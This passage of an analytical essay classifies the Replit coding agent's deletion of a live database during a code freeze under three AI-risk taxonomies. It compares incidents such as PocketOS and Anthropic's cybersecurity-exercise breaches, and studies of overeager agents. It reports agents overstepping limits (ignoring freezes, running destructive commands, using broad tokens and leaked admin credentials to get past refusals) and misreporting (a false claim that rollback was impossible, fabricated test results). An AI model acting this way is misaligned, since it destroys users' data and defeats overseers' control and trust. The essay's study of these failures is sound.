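5.1 works best as a secondary label for the Replit incident. The strongest reason to include it is that Lemkin at first believed the agent's answer about rollback.

### The labels, act by act

The confidence ratings work as they did for the other two schemes. Timing is post-deployment for everything the agent did. It is "Other" for the platform's shared database, because Replit designed the database before Lemkin used it and kept it in place while he did.

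| Act | Entity | Intent | Subdomain | Confidence and main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes during the freeze | AI | Other | 7.3 | Moderate. 7.1 would fit better if the agent had the instruction and overrode it to finish the task |
| Destructive command on live data | AI | Unintentional | 7.3 | Moderate. The loss was clearly unexpected, but the shared database was also a cause |
| Claim that rollback was impossible | AI | Other | 3.1 | High for the subdomain. Masad's explanation points to an innocent error, but some coverage accused the agent of lying |
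| Fabricated data and test results | AI | Other | 3.1 | Low. Only Lemkin has described them, and their purpose is disputed |
| Explanation that it "panicked" | AI | Other | 3.1, if false | Low. Nobody has established whether it has any truth in it |
| Platform's choice to allow access | Human | Unintentional | 7.3 | Moderate. The description of 7.3 includes missing safeguards |

The last row properly classifies the platform's choice, which neither DeepMind's areas nor the International AI Safety Report's headings could do. "Human" combined with 7.3 is a good summary of what went wrong at Replit, where people built a product without a safeguard it needed. This is an advantage of keeping cause and hazard in separate taxonomies.

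The published entry has only one value in each field, so its labels cannot capture any of this. Its written description mentions fabricated test results and the false claim about rollback, but its only subdomain is 7.3. Searching the database for incidents under 3.1 or filtering for human causes would miss the Replit case, and any count of misinformation incidents based on the labels leaves it out.

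The one-subdomain rule made sense for Slattery and colleagues because they were sorting more than 1,500 short descriptions. Most concerned a single hazard, and giving each one label made the totals easy to interpret. Slattery and colleagues also state that the domains overlap. The rule causes more problems for an episode lasting several days. The MIT team's idea of scoring every category for relevance would help, because 7.3 could then get a high score, 3.1 a slightly lower one and 5.1 a low one.

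### The labels on similar incidents

The tool has at least been consistent, giving the same four labels to the Replit deletion and to three other cases in which a coding agent destroyed a user's data.

In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178*, Google's Gemini CLI failed to create a folder, carried on as if the folder existed, and overwrote a product manager's files. The database's editors list this incident as similar to Replit's, and its Japanese page, *インシデント 1178*, displays the MIT labels. In *Incident 1469*, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In *Incident 1433* (2026), Google's Antigravity tool erased an entire drive when it was supposed to clear one project's temporary files.

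The same labels are defensible for all four cases because each involved a released product that destroyed data nobody wanted to lose, but the failures differed. Gemini CLI seems to have misread the result of its own command, and Antigravity aimed a deletion at the wrong place. Neither entry mentions an instruction that the agent disregarded, and "lack of capability" describes both failures well.

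The PocketOS case is closer to Replit's. The agent was working in a staging environment (a test version of the service) and reached the live data with an access token that allowed far more than the task required. One headline quotes it as admitting "I violated every principle I was given". That confession deserves as much caution as the Replit agent's, but the case raises the same questions of whether the agent overrode its instructions and whether "AI" is an adequate answer when somebody had given it such broad access. The labels do not distinguish these two cases from a misdirected delete command.

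Another monitor reached a compatible result for PocketOS using its own categories. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* files the case under safety and under robustness and digital security, lists economic and reputational harm, and attributes the deletion to a misinterpreted task. Its text is also machine-generated, so both results come from automated systems that probably used much the same news coverage.

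The most useful comparison, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), has no MIT labels yet. It concerns Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, whose OpenClaw agent tried to delete her emails although she had told it to ask for approval first. Yue reported that the agent lost her instruction when its software shortened the conversation to save space. A lost instruction is also one possible explanation for the Replit breach, but in Yue's case the user herself gave it as the cause. Under the MIT definitions, her case would fairly clearly be a 7.3. The AI Incident Database entry for a production database deleted in July 2026 by an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also lacks MIT labels.

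### No study of whether people would agree

Identical labels on similar cases show that one tool applies its instructions consistently, but independent people might still choose different labels. Slattery and colleagues say they have not conducted a formal validation study of this, and they recommend testing agreement among labellers from outside their team. In their own work, a single reviewer labelled each risk and consulted the other reviewers where it seemed relevant, so the original labels don't measure agreement either.

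The MIT team's pilot is the closest thing to such a study, but it was designed mainly to test language models. MIT now says the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It also warns that some labels probably still differ from what experts would decide, and that further analysis is needed to confirm trends in the data.

Reviewers seem most likely to disagree about the Replit deletion's entity and about whether it belongs in 7.1 or 7.3. They might well choose 7.1 if they read its short description, but probably not if they read the long one. The MIT team's planned larger study could measure this disagreement, but only if the team deliberately looks for incidents near the boundary, since the database's counts suggest that a random sample of 100 system-failure incidents would contain about three that the tool had placed outside 7.3.

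## Where the three results differ and which facts would change them

The table below lists the labels from all three schemes. A firm label has good support in the published evidence. An arguable label fits better than the alternatives but depends on incomplete evidence or a debatable reading of the definition. An undetermined label is only the leading candidate, because the choice depends on facts that nobody has established. The MIT column gives entity, intent and subdomain, and omits timing because it is not in dispute.

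| Act | DeepMind's risk areas | International AI Safety Report | MIT taxonomies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes during the freeze | Misalignment: arguable | Reliability challenges: arguable | AI, "Other", 7.3 (capability or robustness): arguable |
| Destructive command on live data | Misalignment and mistake: arguable | Reliability challenges: firm | AI, unintentional, 7.3: arguable |
| Claim that rollback was impossible | Mistake: arguable | Reliability challenges: firm | AI, "Other", 3.1 (false information): firm |
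| Fabricated data and test results | Misalignment: undetermined | Reliability challenges: arguable | AI, "Other", 3.1: undetermined |
| Explanation that it "panicked" | Misalignment, if it did any harm: undetermined | Reliability challenges, if false: undetermined | AI, "Other", 3.1, if false: undetermined |
| Platform's choice to allow access | None of the four: firm | Neither heading: firm | Human, unintentional, 7.3: arguable |

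### Why the labels differ

DeepMind's researchers sort harms by what the AI knew. The clearest example is their label for the changes during the freeze. An agent that had received Lemkin's instruction would be misaligned, but one that made the same edits without receiving it would be mistaken.

The International AI Safety Report classifies failures by broad type, so it gives the fabricated test results the same label whether the agent never ran the tests or ran them and hid a failure. In both cases, the agent presented false information to its user as fact.

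MIT's labels depend on how sources present a cause. The intent label for the rollback claim is "Other" because Masad described the claim as an innocent error and some reporters described it as a lie. If every reporter had adopted Masad's explanation, the label would be "Unintentional", even though the agent would be no different.

The destructive command gets two labels under DeepMind's scheme because Shah and colleagues allow their risk areas to overlap. Slattery and colleagues also accept that their domains overlap, but their rule requires a single subdomain, so the command gets only 7.3. A researcher counting incidents would count the deletion twice under DeepMind's scheme and once under Slattery and colleagues'.

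The last difference is in the row for the platform's choice, where only MIT's entity field can be used to identify the people who gave the agent access to live data. This is a normal use of the field, since Slattery and colleagues attribute 38% of the risks in their repository to human decisions and 42% to AI systems. The AI Incident Database labels the MIT entity in its entry as "AI" and lists Replit in a separate field, among the alleged developers and deployers of the system.

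### Differences of wording and real disagreements

Two labels conflict only if they imply incompatible accounts of what happened. By that test, most of the differences in the table are only in wording.

Applied to the destructive command, "reliability challenges" and 7.3 both mean that the system failed to do its job. The three labels for the rollback claim are also close, but DeepMind's "mistake" adds that the agent lacked the information that would have corrected it. The other two labels apply whether or not the agent had that information.

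The labels that differ most are "misalignment" and "reliability challenges", both applied to the changes made during the freeze, but even these are compatible. Bengio and colleagues use "misalignment" for a propensity that an existing system can have rather than a type of incident, so a misaligned system can still produce a reliability failure. They also trace misalignment to much the same causes as the other two groups do, including goal misgeneralisation.

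Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Replit's agent would have failed in a similar way if it had learned to get applications working but not to respect a user's limits. Someone who believed this had happened could classify the cause as DeepMind's "misalignment" and the event as the International AI Safety Report's "reliability challenges".

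The schemes differ on how much a classifier should infer. The DeepMind label for the freeze is an estimate of what was happening inside the model. MIT's rules discourage such estimates, so a person who thought it 60% likely that the agent had overridden Lemkin would write "misalignment" under DeepMind's scheme and "Other" under MIT's. The schemes also differ on whether a classification of AI failures should include a company's design decision.

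The main factual dispute is whether the freeze instruction reached the model. The answer affects classification within the schemes more than the differences between them. It determines whether the deletion counts as misalignment or a mistake under DeepMind's scheme, and it affects the choice between 7.1 and 7.3 under MIT's.

### Changing one fact at a time

Each row of the next table changes only one fact in the fact sheet. Replit's logs could show whether the first three changes are true. The last two contradict the published evidence but help show what the labels depend on.

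| Changed fact | DeepMind's risk areas | International AI Safety Report | MIT taxonomies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The freeze instruction had dropped out of the agent's context | The changes and the command both become mistakes | No change | The intent of the changes becomes "Unintentional", and 7.3 becomes firmer |
| A log shows the agent noting the freeze and going on | Misalignment becomes firm for the changes and the command. The data loss may still be partly a mistake | No change | The changes become "Intentional". The changes and the command move from 7.3 to 7.1 (the AI's own goals) |
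| The agent knew that rollback worked | The rollback claim moves from mistake to misalignment | No change | The rollback claim becomes "Intentional" and moves from 3.1 to 7.1 |
| Nobody could have restored the data | The rollback claim loses its label | The rollback claim loses its label | The rollback claim loses its label |
| Lemkin had approved the command | The command becomes a mistake only | The command's label goes from firm to arguable | The command's entity becomes "Other", and 5.1 (overreliance) becomes a serious candidate |

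The first row depends on how Replit's software handled the `replit.md` file. Hackaday (2025) quotes the agent as saying that both the freeze and the rule about showing changes first came from that file. If the software supplied the file only at the start of a session, both rules could have disappeared together. Changing the classification to "mistake" also assumes a narrow reading of "AI system" as the model alone.

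For the third row, the most convincing evidence would be a log in which the agent listed the saved checkpoints, or opened the rollback guide, before telling Lemkin that no rollback was possible. The agent's later statements about what it had known would be much weaker evidence.

Permanent loss, the case in the fourth row, would have been much worse for Lemkin, but it would have removed a label from the agent because the agent's statement about rollback would have been true. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost, so anyone classifying the event from that article would have treated the agent's claim as accurate. None of the three schemes would label the deletion itself differently if the loss were permanent, though MIT's incident tracker would record the difference in its separate severity ratings.

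The fifth row conflicts with the agent's admission, reported by Fortune, that it had run unauthorised commands. Even if Lemkin had approved the command, "misuse" would still be wrong, because agreeing to a database update is different from wanting to lose the data. If he had approved it because the agent assured him that the update would change nothing, that assurance would be the main failure, and the International AI Safety Report's label would again be well supported.

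DeepMind's scheme is the most sensitive to missing evidence because it has no option for unknown intent, and anyone who applies it has to estimate what the model knew. The MIT labels change about as often in the table, partly because each act has several of them, but a labeller who lacks evidence of intent can record "Other" and correct it later. The International AI Safety Report's scheme is the least sensitive. The deletion would move out of "reliability challenges" only if a log showed something much more extreme, such as the agent preventing Lemkin from stopping it.

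### How Anthropic changed its judgement of its own models

Anthropic revised a similar classification in 2026 after examining the evidence more closely. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published on 30 July 2026, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. At the time, the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models appeared to mistake the real internet for part of a simulation.

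In September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and judged the behaviour misaligned, although it found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. It identified biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Researchers also edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real. At one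 point, this raised the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model kept acting outside the exercise about as often as before.

The incident involving Claude Opus 4.7 is closer to Replit's. The model was looking for a fictional company, found a real one with nearly the same name, downloaded its users' data and deleted a user account. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. Anthropic considered this reckless because the model hardly ever questioned whether it had permission, even though its instructions had never said which systems were off limits. Lemkin, by contrast, had told Replit's agent what it must not do.

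These findings weaken two arguments for treating the Replit deletion as a mere mistake. The first is that the agent didn't try to cover up the deletion. Anthropic found no cover-up either, and DeepMind's definition of misalignment doesn't require one. The second is that the agent believed the command was safe. Even if it did, it may have reached that belief by ignoring evidence against it. By its own account, the agent took the apparently empty database as a reason to act rather than stop.

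Lemkin's instruction could also have been in the text the model received but have had little effect after a long run of the agent's own work. Anthropic's experiments suggest this possibility, which falls between the first two rows of the table of changed facts. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder to leave alone any system that the task did not name. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The company found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

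If the agent still had the instruction, but it had less effect after a few turns without the agent consciously deciding to ignore it, DeepMind's broad definition would still count this as misalignment, because the weakness is in the model. MIT's 7.3 would fit better than 7.1, since this would be a failure of robustness and not evidence of a goal.

Anthropic tested its models for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios and scored them from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which The Stack named as the basis of Replit's agent, were in the highest-scoring group, whose median scores were about 5 to 7. Mythos 5 had a median of 4. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to provoke this behaviour, and its examples involve attacking computers or publishing malicious software, so the scores are weak evidence of how often either model would ignore a freeze.

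### The case for calling it a mistake

Anthropic's researchers read the models' reasoning, reran the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. Nobody outside Replit has this kind of evidence about the database deletion. The researchers concluded that they should not have made strong claims in July about what Claude believed based only on what it said. The same caution applies to the Replit agent's confession, which provides much of the evidence that it knowingly broke a rule.

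Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, points out how hard Lemkin pressed the agent, even asking it to write a grovelling apology to Replit's support staff. Anthropic's tests show how much questioning can change a model's answers. In 75% of replays, Opus 4.7 first said it had authority to access the real company's system. When researchers then asked who had granted that authority and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. Answers given after such questions are poor evidence of what either Opus 4.7 or Replit's agent had believed when it acted.

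The acts also differed. Anthropic's models spent between 10 and 34 hours of active work on each run and had many chances to reconsider, whereas Replit's agent seems to have destroyed the data with a single command that developers use routinely. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its incidents is unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's blog post about recovering from AI errors, describes the Replit deletion and a similar one by Google's Gemini CLI as mistakes by the agents, and many engineers would see them that way.

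Anthropic's other tests weaken the argument from ordinary use. Anthropic also gave models simulated software engineering and data tasks that they could not finish without crossing a boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in about 60% of runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. Lemkin also complained of several breaches, so the deletion is harder to dismiss as a single lapse.

The replays of the Opus 4.7 incident provide a better argument that the deletion was a mistake. In unchanged replays, the model continued to access the real company's system about 69% of the time. A notice on the system saying that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. If the models behind Replit's agent responded to prohibitions in the same way, the deletion would suggest that Lemkin's instruction was missing from the text the agent was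 given, or far back in it. But those models were older, and nobody has published a comparable test of them.

If Replit kept the agent's full context, it could run such a test by replaying the moment before the deletion with the freeze instruction removed, left where it was, or moved to the last line. It would then count how often the agent ran the command in each version.

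## What each label says should be fixed, and what later cases show

Amjad Masad announced Replit's main changes to the product on 20 July 2025, within days of the deletion and without waiting for a test like that. None of the changes depended on what the agent had known, but some of the labels do, and those labels lead to different repairs.

### The repairs that follow from each label

Shah and colleagues put mistakes down to a lack of capability or information, so their main remedy is to make AI systems more capable. For cases that need more assurance, they suggest three further measures:

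- Keep AI out of settings with extreme stakes, such as decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- Use a "shield", a separate system that checks whether each action is safe before it takes effect. An AI system that controlled the cooling of data centres worked partly in this way.
- Deploy in stages, so that problems show up while the system's reach is still small.

The advice about extreme stakes doesn't apply to a database of company profiles. A shield would have helped, because it could have delayed the agent's command until another program worked out which records it would delete. Staged deployment would have kept the agent on test data until Replit had seen how it behaved there.

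The remedies for misalignment start with training. Human raters can miss bad outputs, so Shah and colleagues want AI systems to help find the flaws, for example by having two copies of a model criticise each other's work. They also want developers to find situations where a model behaves badly and train it on them. A coding model's training would then include tasks where the user tells it to stop and it should wait, even if the program still has a bug.

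Their second line of defence is meant for cases where training has failed. Developers would limit what the model can access, run it in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) and log its actions. A monitor that needs little compute would watch everything and pass suspicious cases to a better one.

Separating Replit's agent from live data is a form of access control, which Shah and colleagues list as a remedy for misalignment. They don't include it in their specific remedies for mistakes, although they expect developers to apply ordinary safety engineering there too. An engineer who called the deletion a mistake and applied only the main remedy for mistakes might switch to a better model and leave the shared database in place. Shah and colleagues advise using both sets of remedies for mixed cases, which avoids this problem.

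The label "reliability challenges" comes with no list of fixes because the International AI Safety Report doesn't recommend particular policies. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report found that no combination of current methods eliminates failures. The practical lesson is to expect some failures and make them easy to undo.

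The MIT taxonomies don't prescribe remedies either, but the situations described under subdomain 7.3 suggest some. A model that lacks a skill needs better training, and a product that lacks a safeguard needs one added. The AI Incident Database's entry combines 7.3 with "AI" as the cause, which suggests fixing the model. The hand label for the platform's choice combines 7.3 with "Human", which more directly identifies the shared database as the problem to fix.

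### What Replit changed

Replit introduced separate databases for development and live use, made it easier to restore a project, and started work on a planning mode that lets the agent discuss a project but not change it. Masad also said Replit would make the agent search the company's documentation. The table compares these changes with the labels.

| Change | Effect on the July 2025 loss | Label that leads there |
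|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Would have prevented it, provided that the agent had no other way to reach the live data | MIT's "Human" and 7.3 for the platform's choice, or DeepMind's misalignment (access control) |
| Easier restore | Would have limited it | "Reliability challenges", if some failures are bound to get through |
| Planning mode | Would have prevented it if Lemkin had switched it on for the freeze | DeepMind's misalignment (access control) |
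| Compulsory search of the documentation | None on the deletion, but it would probably have corrected the claim about rollback | DeepMind's mistake (missing information) |

An experiment supports the first row. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents offline as 108 replications, nearly all with a matched control that lacked the suspected cause. In its Replit replication, an agent has to repair a broken search function during a declared code freeze. The program's tests recreate a table of executives each time they run. In the incident version, the tests use a database shared with the live site, so running them to check the repair wipes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

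Agents built on current models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions. The records survived in all 15 control sessions. The freeze applied in both versions, so the separate database protected the data whether or not the agent obeyed the freeze. The replication doesn't show what happened in July 2025, because the researchers chose how the data could be lost. Replit's agent named a different command, `npm run db:push`, and nobody has confirmed its account.

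An easier restore adds less than it might seem, because a working rollback already existed and Lemkin used it. His difficulty was that the agent had told him the rollback would not work. With a visible restore button, he would have depended less on the agent's answer.

The planning mode enforces a freeze that would otherwise be only a request to the agent. However, it protects only users who remember to switch it on, and the agent can't build anything while it is on. Lemkin had been rewriting core pages with the agent earlier on the day of the deletion, so he would have had to switch modes at the right moment.

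### Three later deletions

None of Replit's changes would have helped much when Google's Gemini CLI overwrote a product manager's files later in July 2025, because there was no live database and the user wanted the agent to move the files. The agent needed to check whether its command to create a folder had worked. A more capable model is a sensible remedy here, along with a backup.

In the DataTalks.Club deletion of February 2026, an AI agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a file that records what exists. Kaya and colleagues describe how the agent ran Terraform's `destroy` command while that file was out of date, deleting the production database and its automated snapshots. The data was recovered a day later because Amazon's support staff had access to another snapshot, held internally at Amazon. An easy restore feature would not have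 helped if it relied on the deleted snapshots.

The PocketOS case is the most worrying for anyone relying on Replit's main fix. In April 2026, the company's agent encountered a credential mismatch, found a broad access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The volume held both the production database and the backups. Leung and colleagues note that the agent had reportedly been told not to touch production, but no technical control enforced this.

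The agent was working in staging, so PocketOS already separated test work from live data, but a single token let the agent reach the live data. Railway recovered the data from its own backups and changed its interface so that deletions no longer take effect immediately. That delay would have helped at Replit too, since it protects equally well against a slip and a deliberate override.

The Gemini CLI, PocketOS and Replit cases share MIT labels, but their fixes only partly overlap. Gemini CLI needed to check its own results, PocketOS needed narrower credentials, and Replit needed a second database.

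Kaya and colleagues point out that in the three database cases, instructions failed to stop the agent, and the data was saved by something the agent couldn't reach.

### What decides how much damage an error does

Kaya and colleagues designed their November 2026 study to measure how much depends on the agent, how much on limits placed in front of the database, and how much on the database itself.

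The first part of the study used no AI. Scripts applied 22 typical mistakes, such as removing a table or deleting every row, to four widely used database systems. Some mistakes didn't apply to every system, which left 80 combinations. Without a backup, 68 of these caused permanent loss of protected records, but none did with the minimum backup that each system's makers recommend. Kaya and colleagues treat this as a check that the official instructions work. They made each backup before any ordinary work took place, so the experiment could not measure how much recent work a real restore would lose.

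The second part used small AI models as the agents. With the standard set-up, the share of trials with permanent loss ranged from zero in 432 trials on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra had no permanent losses because it automatically saves a snapshot before it empties or removes a table, and the researchers could restore the data from those snapshots. The agents using it were no more careful than the others. The rate of permanent loss varied about as much between models as between databases, from 3% to 17%.

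These figures are too high as a measure of lost original data, because in more than half of the trials with permanent loss, the agent had destroyed only a backup copy kept next to the real table. One task made this likely, because its instructions were to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the backup wasn't on it.

The study also tested "least privilege", giving the agent an account with only the rights its work requires. The restricted accounts generally could not remove whole tables, but on most systems they could still delete rows. On PostgreSQL, agents destroyed original records in 21 of 432 trials with the full account and in the same number with the restricted one. When PostgreSQL blocked an agent from emptying or removing a table, the agent sometimes deleted the rows instead. On Valkey, restricting the account eliminated the loss of original records. Agents there had mostly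 used a single command that wipes a whole database, which the restricted account could not run.

Whether a restricted account would have protected Lemkin's data depends on which command deleted it. `npm run db:push` changes a database's structure, and the database would have rejected it from an account without permission to make such changes. If an earlier command had deleted the rows one by one, the restriction might not have helped. A separate development database would have protected the data in either case, while letting the agent change the structure of the test copy, which it needed to do to build anything.

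One finding resembles PocketOS. The researchers had left an administrator's login details in a table. Among trials with restricted accounts in the main experiment, the details appeared in an agent's results 106 times, and the agent used them 24 times, usually just after the database had refused a change the user had asked for. "Lack of capability" describes this behaviour poorly, since working around a refusal takes some skill.

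These percentages are weak evidence about Replit's agent because the models were so small. The findings about snapshots, backups and permissions should apply better to it, because those work the same way whichever model sends the command.

### Repeating a rule and explaining a danger

Lemkin tried to protect his data by repeating his instructions in capital letters. Wang and colleagues tested something similar. For each of five models, they changed one element of the replications in which that model had failed most often and reran the sessions.

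| Change to the session | Share of sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note after each result | 83% to 98% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A note stating the dangerous fact | 58% to 82% |
| A note stating the fact and its consequence | About 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and up to 62% for the others |

In the Replit replication, the most effective note told the agent that the tests would delete the production database. If this result carries over to the real case, one sentence saying that the agent was connected to live data would have protected Lemkin better than a twelfth warning. Lemkin couldn't have written that sentence because he didn't know about the connection, but Replit could have put it in the agent's instructions.

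*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. It measures how often agents go beyond what a user has authorised during a harmless task. In one scenario, the user asks for a messy folder to be tidied, and an overeager agent also deletes the only copy of some production passwords. Stating the limits helped a good deal. In 76 paired tasks, removing the passage that set out the agent's permissions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 3.9% to 15.8%.

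The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because Wang and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the models had already failed, so a rule had less chance of working. When Qu and colleagues also varied other features of the tasks, the benefit for one model, GLM-4.6, fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. Clear limits are worth stating, but they are unreliable as the only protection.

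Wang and colleagues also investigated the question that DeepMind's labels depend on. For each of 208 sessions that had ended in harm, they returned to the first harmful step and had the same model choose again five times. They then repeated this with a single edit to what the model had read.

In 53 sessions, adding a warning at least halved the harm, whether the warning came early or just before the harmful step. The model had apparently been missing information, which fits the label "mistake". In 42 others, the model kept taking the harmful step even when the last thing it had read contained a warning. That looks much more like misalignment in DeepMind's broad sense. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did this in 22 of 49 sessions and GPT-5.6-luna in none of 34, so the right label for an incident may depend on which model was running.

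### The product around the model

How often a coding agent takes unauthorised actions depends on the product as well as the model. Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 tests across 500 scenarios, four coding products and six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorised actions in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code, but in only 1.1% inside OpenHands, which pauses for confirmation before continuing. The largest gap between two models in the same product was 15.9 points, compared with 26.6 points here.

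OpenHands agents completed 74.8% of tasks across the models that the products shared, against 69.9% for Claude Code, so OpenHands's lower rate of unauthorised action didn't come from getting less done. The comparison of those rates slightly favours OpenHands, because the researchers left out its runs that timed out. They also didn't test the separate permission checks that some coding products offer, so the rates in everyday use may be lower.

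The researchers checked 50 of their automatic verdicts by hand. The automatic checker caught every real case in the sample, but about a quarter of the runs it flagged were false alarms, all in one type of scenario. These errors make the exact percentages less certain, but the difference between products is too large for them to overturn.

Qu and colleagues describe overeager behaviour as a problem of authorisation rather than capability, since an agent can do its job perfectly and still delete something it had no permission to touch. They cite the Replit deletion as an example, which adds to the case against the words "lack of capability" in the title of 7.3.

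A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (2026), found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of products and models. Its scenarios were built to provoke such behaviour, so the figure doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see it.

For Replit, these results support changing the product first. A company that builds on another company's model can't easily retrain it, but it can make its own agent stop and ask for approval. The drawback is that people who have to approve every step get less done or start approving without reading. Wang and colleagues tested a simulated user who approved only what the task required, and none of the five models caused harm. But GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks with this user, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence.

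### Whether more capable models made deletions rarer

If a lack of capability caused the Replit deletion, similar events should become rarer as models improve. The evidence on this is mixed.

Some mistakes seem to have gone away. Wang and colleagues found 23 replications that their five current models handled safely but that older or weaker models still failed. They tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 separately, and on the 63 replications it could run, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models. In six sessions of the Replit replication inside the commercial products Codex CLI and Claude Code, the agents asked for permission and deleted nothing.

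Greater skill could also help a lot. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair faults in realistic running systems without damaging anything else, and the best configuration succeeded 64.3% of the time. The paper also cites a separate benchmark in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of database faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

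However, reported incidents without an attacker in Wang and colleagues' catalogue rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, about seven times the earlier monthly rate. The number of reports depends on how much people use agents, how often each use goes wrong and how many failures somebody publishes, so the rise doesn't show that agents go wrong more often per use. Even if the risk per use had halved, a fourteenfold rise in use and reporting combined would produce the same increase. Nobody has published the figures needed to separate these factors.

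Capability may also affect how much risk people take. People are more willing to connect an agent to live systems if it rarely fails, so its remaining failures can do more damage. This argument is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly.

The narrower experimental evidence suggests that capability isn't the main influence on harm. Differences between the replications explained 75% of the variation in Wang and colleagues' harm rates, while differences between models explained only 2%. Kaya and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger size among their small models, with permanent losses of 12.0%, 10.8% and 12.7% for models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters. Both studies tested a limited selection of models, and a much stronger model might not fit the pattern.

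The prediction probably holds for errors like Gemini CLI's, where the agent misunderstood the state of a computer. It is less convincing for violating a code freeze, because in Anthropic's simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to cross a boundary only slightly less often than the older Sonnet 4.6. The "lack of capability" label covers both kinds of failure, so it can lead people to expect too much improvement from better models.

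### How the label changes the count

The choice between MIT's subdomains 7.1 and 7.3 mainly affects the total for 7.1. The AI Incident Database has 253 incidents under 7.3 and at most eight under 7.1, so moving Replit and PocketOS to 7.1 would lower the 7.3 total by less than 1% and raise the 7.1 total by at least a quarter.

Someone who wants to know how often AI systems act against people's wishes might reasonably search under 7.1 (the AI's own goals) and would not find the Replit deletion. They might conclude that such behaviour is almost unknown outside laboratories, when the count is low partly because each incident gets only one subdomain. But if every broken instruction went under 7.1, readers could mistake a rise in careless database commands for a rise in AI systems with goals of their own.

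A better design would record what happened separately from why. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with a catalogue of 487 records about AI agents. It merges duplicate reports and requires a source and a supporting quotation for every record. Separate fields show whether the agent acted or was the target, whether there was an attacker, how independent the agent was, and whether anyone suffered real harm. The Replit deletion, record AIR-2025-0061, is labelled "semi-autonomous" because Lemkin had delegated the work but did not approve each command.

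Only 92 of the registry's 487 records are failures without an attacker, but 87 of those involved real harm. They make up 47% of the 184 records with real harm. Security researchers had responsibly reported 199 weaknesses to the companies concerned, and only two of those records involved real harm. A simple count of "AI agent incidents" would give a demonstrated weakness the same weight as a deleted database.

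Kumar and colleagues also allow several mechanism labels per incident, with an average of 2.14 for each record the labels cover. A deletion can therefore count as both unsafe use of a legitimate tool and misuse of credentials, and nobody has to decide which was more important.

The registry has serious limits. It contains only what people chose to publish, and its largest source is one security researcher's website. It has no figures for how many agents are in use, so it can't be used to calculate failure rates, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. For 390 records, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked. A second person reviewed every label but could see the original choices, so the review doesn't measure independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for AI agents, so the company has an interest in how serious the problem looks.

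The registry's main fields also don't record whether an instruction reached the model, so they can't be used to tell whether the Replit deletion was a mistake or misalignment in DeepMind's taxonomy. Wang and colleagues get a little closer by listing "instruction disregard" as a separate cause, which covers 7 of the 72 incidents in their catalogue that caused real-world harm. When another model labelled those 72 incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it agreed with them on the cause of 55. But the category relies on public reports, which usually show that a user gave an instruction and seldom show whether the model still had it.

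A field with the values "received", "not received" and "unknown" would be an easy improvement. The Replit case would get "unknown", and anyone counting misaligned behaviour could then report a range instead of leaving the case out.

### Whether labels matter if the same limits always help

An engineer could object that classifying the failure is unnecessary, because separate databases, narrow credentials and backups that the agent could not reach would have helped whether it misunderstood the situation or ignored an order. Leung and colleagues similarly advise investigators of insurance claims to reconstruct the chain of causes before relying on a label such as "AI incident".

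The objection is mostly right for Replit in July 2025. The shared database was dangerous under every explanation, so it would have been foolish to wait for a settled classification before fixing it. The evidence from later cases gives no reason to delay such repairs.

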